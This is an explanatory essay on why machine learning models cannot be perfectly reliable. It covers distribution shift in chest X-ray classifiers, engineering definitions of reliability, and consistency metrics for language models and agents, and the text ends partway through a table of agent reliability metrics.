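# The reliability of machine learning models and why new situations keep it from being perfect

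## How models are trained, tested and put to use

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. A model is reliable, roughly, if it keeps performing as required over a stated period and under stated conditions. It is perfectly reliable if it never fails. People often argue that no model can be perfectly reliable, because each one will eventually be used in a situation that its examples left out. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how people build and test a model, and of what can change once they put it to use.

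Chest X-rays are a convenient example because several hospitals have released large collections of them. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both, unchanged, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. The figures below are for the first classifier, a convolutional neural network, which is a standard design for images. It scores each X-ray for fourteen findings, such as an enlarged heart or edema (fluid in the lungs).

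### Training and testing

Each training example pairs an input, here an X-ray, with a label, the answer that counts as correct for it. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for each finding, so some of them are wrong. The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the network's scores move closer to the labels. The numbers are fixed when training ends, and the formula with those numbers is the learned rule. The network is never given a description of edema, so its rule relies on whatever patterns in the 76,491 training X-rays happened to predict the label.

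For each finding, the researchers also chose a threshold score above which the classifier flags the finding as present. They set these thresholds using another 13,795 NIH X-rays.

A close match to the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a flexible enough rule can match almost anything. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, give the extreme case of a deep neural network trained on random noise, which fits the noise closely but fails on the next sample. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. In the X-ray study, the held-out test set had 21,834 X-rays from 6,161 patients, none of whom appeared in the training data. Splitting by patient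 matters because two X-rays of the same chest look alike, so a network trained on one would have an unfair advantage on the other.

On this test set the classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.847. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

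### What a test score guarantees

Using a test score to predict a model's future performance requires an assumption about where cases come from. A distribution specifies how likely each kind of case is to appear. The training distribution describes the examples the model learns from, the test distribution describes the examples its developers test it on, and the deployment distribution describes the real cases it handles afterwards. The usual assumption is that all three are the same and that cases are drawn independently, so knowing one case doesn't help predict the next. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

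Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the conditions a test score must meet to measure performance on new cases. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be i.i.d. samples from the distribution of interest, and there must be enough of them. The error rate on the test set then estimates the true error rate, which is the average over every case the distribution could produce.

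The guarantee takes the form of a probability. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the general shape: with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error and the true error differ by no more than ε. For a single fixed model and n independent test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the numbers:

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

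Suppose the NIH test set had one X-ray from each of its 6,161 patients. Setting ε to 0.02 gives a bound of about 0.014. The measured error rate on any one finding would then lie within two percentage points of the true rate with a probability above 98 percent. (The real test set has several X-rays for many patients, and these are not independent of one another, so its 21,834 X-rays carry less information than the same number of patients would.)

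This strong result does not depend on how the network works inside, but it has limits even when every assumption holds. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the procedure of drawing a test set, so an unlucky draw can still mislead. The guarantee also covers only one use of the test set, because a developer who adjusts the model after seeing its score and tests it again on the same data loses the independence that the guarantee needs. It bounds the average error, which does not show which patients the errors affect. Even if a model made no errors on 6,161 independent cases, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 1 in 2,000, not that it is zero.

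### What happens when deployment differs

If the deployment distribution differs from the one the test cases came from, the guarantee no longer holds. The model may still perform well, but its old test score is no longer a reason to expect it to.

The X-ray classifier's results were uneven. On the eight findings that NIH and Stanford both label, its average AUROC fell modestly, from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. The thresholds transferred much less well. With the same threshold, the classifier flagged 42.4 percent of the X-rays that had edema at NIH but only 0.8 percent, or one out of 121, at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with edema above the others fairly well, but nearly all of their scores fell below the threshold. In Hanoi, the average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare. They think cleaner labels are a likely reason, since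 five radiologists had agreed on each label there.

Other studies found bigger drops in how well models rank cases. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out X-rays from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an early and much-discussed study, reports on a classifier trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. In three of the study's five comparisons, performance was significantly worse on outside X-rays than on new X-rays from the training sources.

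A model's performance can drop even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from a single institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, whose collection ran almost a year longer.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

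A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In the usual notation, X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input. The definitions here follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

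**The inputs change (covariate shift).** P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Radiographers can send the beam through the chest from back to front or from front to back, and the two views look different. Front-to-back views made up 38 percent of the NIH test X-rays, about 84 percent of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view, and none of the Hanoi X-rays. If the correct reading of a given X-ray would be the same at all three places, only the mix of inputs has changed. *From Adults to Children* (2026) examines a more drastic change of inputs, moving a classifier from adults to children.

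**The frequency of the answers changes (label shift).** P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y) stays the same because each condition looks the same as before. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 1.2 percent of NIH X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai. If pneumonia looks the same in both places, then by Bayes' rule an ambiguous X-ray that has a 10 percent probability of pneumonia at NIH would have about an 83 percent probability at Mount Sinai. A model that still reports 10 percent there is badly wrong, even though nothing about the X-ray is unusual.

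**The right answer for the same input changes (concept shift).** P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, because people have changed what counts as correct. Concept shift accounts for part of the pneumonia gap just described. Mount Sinai's labelling software marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. The same X-ray with the same report could count as pneumonia at Mount Sinai and as clear at NIH. Definitions also change over time. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe kind of shift, because the relation the model learned is out of date.

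Real shifts are usually mixtures of different types, at least in healthcare, according to Butler and colleagues. Label shift, for example, cannot fully explain the edema failure. Edema was far more common in the Stanford test set than in the NIH one (16.8 percent of X-rays against 2.2 percent), but under pure label shift, X-rays with edema would look the same as before, and the classifier would still catch 42 percent of them. Either edema looked different on the Stanford X-rays, or the Stanford radiologists counted different X-rays as edema than the NIH software did. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

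Sometimes it is unclear, even in principle, whether concept shift has occurred. Concept shift means that the right answer for the same input differs between two places, so identifying it requires inputs that could occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition fails without such overlap. X-rays from different hospitals may have almost no overlap. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it got 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays right, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

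### Language models and agents

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, fit this scheme less neatly. During the main phase of training, the input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. The deployment distribution is whatever people type, which is far more varied than the X-rays a hospital takes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers such models very likely to encounter situations unlike those their developers trained and tested them for, because people use them in so many settings.

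Changing only the wording of a request can also change a model's result. Akhtar and colleagues show this with vision-language models, which score an X-ray by how well it matches a written description. For one such model, CheXficient, rephrasing the descriptions to state whether tuberculosis was "present" or "absent" lowered the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.622 on the same images. It is also hard to keep test data separate from the training data of models that learn from very large collections. CheXficient's developers list the Hanoi collection among its training sources. Akhtar and colleagues found no record that the other models had trained on it, but could not rule this out.

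Agents are models that take actions through tools, for example by running code or filling in web forms. They depart from the i.i.d. assumption in a more basic way. An X-ray classifier has no influence over which patient comes next, but an agent's next input depends on its last action. Its successive inputs are therefore not independent, and its actions partly determine the distribution they come from. If it deletes the wrong file at step three, everything from step four onward may be unlike anything in its training data. Simpler models can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Grote and colleagues mention epidemiological forecasts, which inform lockdown decisions and so alter the epidemic they predict.

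### The argument in numbered premises

The argument against perfect reliability draws on this picture, and versions of its steps turn up throughout the engineering literature. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, observes that traditional methods assume one unchanging distribution and break down when it changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". It adds that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will enter. A textbook chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, imagines a driverless train whose camera system detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training images had none. Its advice is to expect mistakes from any model. Set out in full, the argument runs:

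1. Training data leave some situations out.
2. Some of these situations will occur in deployment.
3. The model will be wrong on some of them.

Therefore, no model is perfectly reliable.

The Hanoi X-ray collection, for example, covers only adults, so a classifier trained on it would have no examples of infants (premise 1). A hospital that used the classifier for long enough might well X-ray an infant (premise 2). The classifier would still produce a score, and on some infants its decision would be wrong (premise 3). Because perfect reliability means never failing, one such error would be enough to rule it out.

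The argument does not assume distribution shift. A condition that affects one patient in a million could easily be absent from 76,491 training X-rays and then turn up at the same hospital a year later, even if the distribution has not changed. Shift can also occur when the training data includes every kind of X-ray the model will see, for example when pneumonia goes from rare to common.

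## What it means for a model to be reliable

Whether a single error makes a model unreliable depends on the definition of reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The definition comes from electrical engineering. NIST took it from *Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They had taken it from *reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary.

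NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) adds that reliability in AI is a goal of "overall correctness" under the "conditions of expected use", over a period that can include the system's "entire lifetime". NIST notes that it is revising the framework, but the changes the White House ordered in July 2025 concern other subjects, such as misinformation and climate change.

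This definition is easy to apply to a pump but harder to apply to a learned model, because the model's developer or user still has to decide part of what each clause means.

### Requirements, failures and time

"As required" means that somebody has to define failure, and CSET points out that NIST's definition leaves this open. If the requirement is an average AUROC of at least 0.8, the chest X-ray classifier met it at Stanford with 0.824. If the requirement is to flag edema whenever it is present, the classifier failed on 120 of 121 X-rays. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would also count unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorized actions, as failures. For language models, they even count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. The argument against perfect reliability assumes a simpler but strict requirement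 that every output be right, whereas a model could meet a requirement about averages despite making mistakes every day.

"Without failure" and "for a given time interval" belong together. A second dictionary entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, combines them into a number, the probability that an item performs as required throughout the interval. For a pump, this number falls with time because parts wear out. A trained classifier doesn't wear out, and it will give the same X-ray the same score in ten years. What changes is which X-rays arrive, so it makes more sense to measure the interval in cases than in hours. If the model has the same probability p of failing on each case, and the cases are independent, its reliability over n cases is

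R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, about the lowest the NIH test set could establish, has a 61 percent chance of reading 1,000 X-rays without an error and a 0.7 percent chance of reading 10,000 without one. To have a 95 percent chance of reading 100,000 without an error, it would need an error rate of about one in two million. If the error rate is above zero, the chance of having no errors approaches zero as the number of X-rays grows. Perfect reliability over an unlimited run of such cases therefore requires an error rate of exactly zero.

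Electropedia notes that engineers usually also assume the item works at the start of the interval. This can be false for a learned model. The X-ray classifier failed at Stanford even though nothing in it had broken.

### Given conditions

The last clause, about conditions, is the hardest to apply to a model. Electropedia lists kinds of conditions such as mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. An engineer can write down the temperatures and pressures a pump must withstand, and a gauge can show whether the pump is operating within them. For a model, the most important condition is which inputs it receives, and no gauge can show whether a new X-ray is similar enough to those the model was trained on.

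Some researchers have tried to make the clause precise. Pan and colleagues ask developers to specify an operational envelope, which covers the intended users, the input distributions, the tools the system relies on, the changes they expect and the attacks it may face. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) instead uses an operational profile, which specifies how likely each input is in actual use. It treats reliability as generalizability times robustness, meaning how well the model handles a new case from the profile and how well it handles small variations around that case. This is more exact, but the result depends on the accuracy of the profile, which changes when, for example, a hospital opens a children's ward.

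Whether a model counts as perfectly reliable can depend on the conditions chosen to define reliability. If the conditions are "X-rays that resemble the training data", a new situation falls outside them, and an error there doesn't count as a failure of reliability. The same error does count if the conditions are "whatever X-rays the hospital takes". A developer who is free to choose the conditions after seeing the model's errors can therefore exclude any of them.

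Users should be able to check whether the conditions hold. A hospital can check "adults only" because it knows its patients' ages. But no one could have written a condition that excluded the edema failure at Stanford, because it is still unclear what differed about those X-rays.

Maintaining a model often means retraining it, which in effect produces a new item. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its instructions or its tools change, and that developers must then retest whatever the change affects. NIST's "entire lifetime" may therefore cover several models, each of which needs its own evidence.

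### Accuracy, robustness, calibration and safety

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, and it can be high even for a useless model. Only 2.2 percent of the NIH test X-rays showed edema, so a program that always answered "no edema" would be 97.8 percent accurate but would miss every patient who had it.

Two models can both be 99 percent accurate on the same 10,000 patients but differ in how they fail. One makes its errors at random, as a language model might if its answers vary from run to run. The other fails on the same 100 patients every time, so its reliability for them is zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such models. Taking the majority answer from three runs would cut the first model's error rate to about 3 in 10,000 if the runs were independent, but would not help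 the second.

Which model is better depends on whether anyone knows who the 100 patients are. If they all turn out to have pacemakers, a hospital can exclude people with pacemakers from the given conditions, and the second model will then be right about everyone else. The hospital can't exclude random errors this way.

NIST, following ISO/IEC, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". That level doesn't have to be high, so a model that is wrong about 70 percent of patients in every hospital is perfectly robust. A model can also be perfectly consistent and always wrong. An agent that fails every time gets the highest possible score on one of the consistency measures that Rabanser and colleagues use. A clock that is always five minutes fast is consistent too, but it isn't reliable because it doesn't perform as required,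 although people sometimes call such things reliable and a predictable error is easier to correct. The ISO/IEC vocabulary's second definition of reliability, for cybersecurity, also excludes the clock because it requires "consistent intended behaviour and results". Conversely, a classifier that works on only one make of scanner isn't robust, but it can be reliable if the stated conditions include only that make.

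A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gave every NIH X-ray a 2.2 percent probability of edema would be perfectly calibrated on those X-rays, although it could not tell a sick patient from a healthy one. The same model would be badly calibrated at Stanford, where edema was far more common. A model that is always right but reports only 60 percent confidence is also poorly calibrated, but it is still reliable unless users also require the confidence figure to be accurate.

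Safety is about harm, so a system can be safe but unreliable. A delivery robot that stops at every puddle, for example, may fail ten times a day without hurting anyone. A system can also meet its specification every time and still injure people because the specification left something out. Reliability as a probability counts all failures alike, whereas NIST asks evaluators to consider that some failures do more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

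### When past performance justifies reliance

Even with a definition of reliability, we still have to ask when anyone is entitled to believe that a particular model is reliable. Grote and colleagues approach this question by sorting threats to reliability into those that arise when people develop a model, when they deploy it, and when they adapt their own work to it.

Judging a rule during development is difficult because the same data are also used to choose it. The seriousness of this problem depends on the capacity of the set of rules being considered, which is roughly how much the best-fitting rule changes when the data change a little. Moving one data point barely changes the best-fitting straight line, but it can greatly change the best-fitting fifth-degree polynomial. When capacity is limited, statistical learning theory bounds the gap between a rule's accuracy on the training data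 and its true accuracy. Deep neural networks usually have too much capacity for these bounds to be useful. They often work well on new cases anyway, and no widely accepted theory explains why, so the main evidence of their accuracy is how they perform on held-out data.

Deployment brings the distribution shifts described earlier, including those that a model causes itself. It also exposes shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as annotations in the margin of a medical image. Grote and colleagues caution that shortcuts can be hard to recognize. Unless researchers know what causes what in a field, they may be unable to tell whether a pattern will hold elsewhere. Deployed models can also face adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model get it wrong.

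Adaptation threats come from the people around the model. A doctor has other evidence, and often an opinion already, and has to decide how much weight to give the model's output. An accurate model can make a doctor's decisions worse if the doctor defers to it in the wrong cases, and testing the model alone cannot detect this. Grote and colleagues would ideally like randomized clinical trials, although these have their own methodological problems when the treatment is software.

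On the statistical view, past performance justifies reliance only if new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Computational reliabilism, which philosophers first developed for computer simulations, is broader. It holds that people can be justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs even if they don't understand how it works. Four things support that trust: formal checks and benchmark tests, tests under varied conditions, a record of earlier successes and failures in the field, and the judgment of experts. Grote and colleagues raise a good objection to the last two, which is that they presuppose a field with settled standards for using models, and machine learning tends to unsettle those standards. Judges, for example, disagree about how far to rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk, so their practice can't yet justify trusting the algorithm.

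Philosophers also disagree about how far reliability must extend beyond the cases that occurred. In the survey by Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh argues that an accurate model produces knowledge only if it uses the right features and would also have been right in circumstances that did not arise. Buijsman requires a model to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, provided the range is wide enough that its success isn't an accident. Buijsman's view fits the engineering definition better, since both tie reliability to a limited set of conditions. Neither philosopher requires a model that never errs, so an argument against perfect reliability would not by itself show that people are wrong to rely on models.

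### A study of five reliability measures

Engineers need to measure reliability to improve it, but no single score covers all of these properties. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, July 2023) examined whether a model that does well on one measure also does well on others. The Stanford team tested 521 image classifiers, 234 that other researchers had already trained and 287 of its own.

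The classifiers performed three tasks. The first was to identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. The second was to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onward. The third was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, training on tissue images from three hospitals and testing on images from other hospitals.

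Each model received five scores, on which higher is better:

| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | Share of correct answers on new cases from the training distribution |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data, averaged over two real shifts and one artificial one |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it, where an attack may change each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range |
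| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on familiar and shifted data |
| Out-of-distribution detection | AUROC for separating familiar inputs from foreign ones, such as random noise or images from the other tasks |

The scores were largely unrelated. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so differences in one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models more robust to distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated. Corso and colleagues attribute the general pattern to underspecification: a modern network has so many adjustable numbers that very different rules can do equally well on one measure, so selecting a model for its accuracy barely constrains its other properties.

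Several methods helped with only one property. Adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to resist attacks, was the only method that consistently improved adversarial robustness, but it lowered accuracy on the wildlife task. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's stated confidence after training without changing its answers, improved calibration and little else. Methods that use information about subgroups in the data, such as which camera took a picture, are meant to improve robustness to distribution shift but did not do so consistently.

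Other changes improved several properties at once. Corso and colleagues averaged the five scores into an overall score and compared the best model of each type with the best ordinary one. Starting from a pre-trained model, one already trained on a large general collection of images, raised the overall score by about 0.08 on average across the three tasks. It helped most with robustness to distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection. Adding altered copies of the training images also raised the score by about 0.08, and combining the outputs of several models raised it by 0.12.

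According to CSET's simpler summary of the study, almost every change improved only one measure, and pre-training was the most promising exception. The summary also reports that altered copies of images brought no clear improvement in calibration, whereas the paper found that their largest gains were in calibration. The paper's figures are the better guide, though comparing the best model of each type favors types with more models.

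None of the five scores measures reliability as NIST defines it, because they are averages over a test set, with no stated period and no threshold for failure. Corso and colleagues left out thresholds because these vary so much between uses. They note that in aviation the permitted failure rate can be as low as one in a billion per hour.

Later work has supported the finding that a model that does well on one measure of reliability may not do well on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training and found that accuracy was a poor predictor of how well they detected out-of-distribution inputs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) found that two models with similar accuracy, calibration and resistance to noise did not necessarily measure the same thing.

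The evidence on pre-training is more mixed than it was in 2023. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as a new breed of dog. In one comparison, accuracy was lower on new subtypes than on familiar ones by 30.3 percentage points for networks trained from scratch and 28.0 points for pre-trained networks. Pre-training helped calibration more, narrowing the calibration gap between familiar and new subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The models' confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on new subtypes. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it changes the confidence scores but not their order.

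For models that analyze satellite data, pre-training on satellite images may not improve robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a benchmark of eight such models in which satellite pre-training gave no advantage over pre-training on everyday photographs or over ordinary training, and performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent on out-of-distribution data in every case. The paper's own tests showed that good calibration on clean data is a poor guide to calibration after a shift. Pre-training is useful, but developers have to check its benefits for each task, including under the shifts they expect.

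### Three senses of perfect reliability

If reliability is relative to conditions, so is perfect reliability. "Never failing" can mean at least three things, depending on which inputs count.

Under one definition, a reliable model makes **no error on any possible input**. This standard is extreme for images. A grayscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10^120,000 forms, and most of them look like noise and have no right answer. Even if only X-rays count, a model fails the standard if it misreads a single one, including one that an attacker has altered and that no hospital would ever take. The standard can be met for some tasks. A model that adds two single-digit numbers has only 100 possible inputs, so its developers can check them all.

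**No error on the inputs that actually arrive.** This standard counts only the cases the model meets during the stated period. A model with many hidden faults can pass if none of them comes up, and a model can also pass by luck if the period is short. A clean record is therefore weaker than a guarantee, which would require zero probability of failure over the period.

In one sense, a model is reliable if it makes no errors on the inputs it answers. A model may avoid errors by abstaining on difficult cases, and Pan and colleagues count a justified refusal as a success. But a model that abstained on every case would never be wrong, so this sense of reliability means little unless the model's coverage, the share of cases it answers, is also reported.

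Perfect reliability can mean never erring on any possible input, never erring on the inputs the model receives, or never erring on the inputs it answers. Each standard implies the next, but not the reverse, so an argument can rule out perfection on all possible inputs without ruling out the weaker kinds.

The classifier trained only on adults illustrates the difference. If it would misread some infant's X-ray, it is not perfect on all possible inputs, even if no hospital ever shows it one. Showing that it will fail on the inputs that arrive also requires premise 2, that such an X-ray will arrive during the stated period. If the classifier can abstain, the argument still lacks a premise stating that it will answer when it should have declined. The argument therefore has to be judged separately for each sense of "reliable".

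## Measuring consistency over repeated and reworded tasks

A language model can fail on a request that it handled correctly a minute earlier. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different answers. An agent's runs can differ even more because each action affects the input to the next step. Even with the random choice switched off, small differences in how a busy server rounds its arithmetic can change the output. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this variation, so researchers run the same task several times, or reword it, and count how often the model still succeeds.

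### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Suppose a model makes k attempts at one task. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 96 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 1 − 0.04⁴, or 99.9997 percent. Its chance of succeeding on all four (pass^4) is 0.96⁴, or about 85 percent, so about one in seven sets of four attempts includes a failure.

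Which measure to use depends on whether someone checks the output before it is used. A programmer who can run each proposed solution against a set of tests needs only one that works, so pass@k is the relevant measure. An airline whose agent issues refunds without review needs every attempt to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

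Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators run the task N times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(N, k), the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. A model that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs gets 0.80 for k = 4, whereas raising the observed success rate of 0.95 to the fourth power gives 0.81. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed rate to a power overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

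A model that succeeds in every run may still have less than a 100 percent chance of success. A model with an 86 percent chance per attempt would succeed in all 20 of its runs about one time in twenty.

Evaluators should calculate these scores for each task separately and then average them. Milletarì and Kundu give an example of an agent with two tasks. Its success rate is 20 percent on the task that makes up three quarters of its work and 80 percent on the other. Its average success rate is 35 percent, which would give a 1.5 percent chance (0.35⁴) of four straight successes. But the true chance of four straight successes on a task drawn from this mix is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the easier task.

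### Errors over many steps

The formula for pass^k also describes a single task with many steps, if every step has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that reads a long series of X-rays, but for the agent a single error can ruin the whole task.

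The calculation that makes long tasks look nearly hopeless assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts a 1 percent error rate to 0.1 percent, which raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent. There is some evidence that agents recover from tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused timeouts and similar faults with a probability of 0.2. Twelve of the fifteen agents kept at least 95 percent of their normal accuracy, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. However, error messages from tools are easy to notice. The tests did not inject plausible but wrong intermediate results, which are harder to catch.

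The average error rate doesn't determine how many tasks are free of errors either, because errors can be spread in different ways. If tasks have 100 steps and 1 percent of all steps go wrong, every task might contain exactly one wrong step, which leaves no task free of errors. Or one task in a hundred might go wrong at every step and the others at none, which leaves 99 percent free of errors. The 37 percent from the independence assumption lies between these extremes. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start and then carries out the wrong job is closer to the second pattern. The safest way to learn how often an agent finishes long tasks is therefore to test it on them.

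### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google (2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy. They used 544 text prompts, some with a picture, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

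The researchers selected prompts that cause models to fail, so the prompts don't represent what people ordinarily ask. They started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, and listed 23 basic skills based on these and other known failures. They then wrote new prompts that each tested one skill. Each prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and failing it had to look absurd for a model so capable elsewhere. The final benchmark covers 20 of the skills.

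The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the strictest score, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Among twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6 percent, although all twelve scored at least 98.5 percent on family pass@4, the corresponding measure of a model's best performance.

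Family pass^4 requires a model to answer correctly on all four attempts at each of the four variants in a family, for a total of 16 right answers. The published scores rule out a laxer reading in which four right answers would be enough, because one of the five best models scored only 80.5 percent. Under the laxer reading, a model with 96 percent accuracy would score at least 84 percent, or 82 percent if the 96 is rounded, since each required answer can lower the score by no more than the model's error rate.

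If errors were independent, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent, of families. It would make at least one error in about 52 of the 136 families, whereas the five best models did so in about 19 on average. Their errors must therefore cluster on particular prompts or families. Their average is close to that of a model that fails 3 percent of prompts every time, each in a different family, and never fails any other prompt. Such a model would get all 16 answers right in 88 percent of families. Prompts that fail every time can't be the whole explanation, since the model at 80.5 percent must also have failed some prompts only some of the time.

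Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts, and more reasoning does not bring it closer to the answer.

These scores may not reflect everyday reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability under intended use. A test of representative cases may find fewer unknown faults, but it gives better evidence of how a model will perform for its users. *Humanity's First Exam* is mostly the first kind, because it includes only prompts that a model failed. It shows that leading models have faults on easy questions and how consistently those faults recur, but a user's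 own error rate could be much lower. The filter may also bias the scores against the five models on the panel, since a prompt could qualify just because one of them failed it by bad luck. The design requires only that a majority of people can complete each task, which is a lower bar than 16 right answers out of 16.

Comparisons over time will need the same care. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly over six months. It also invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If the benchmark keeps replacing questions that models can answer with ones they can't, its scores could stay flat while the models improve.

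### Princeton's reliability metrics for agents

*Humanity's First Exam* deliberately leaves out tools and long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents, and measured more than whether repeated attempts succeed. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, and measured these with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
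|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time, money and other resources |
| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail; when data formats or tool interfaces change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (how well stated confidence separates successes from failures); the Brier score, which combines the two |
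| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; how harmful the violations are |

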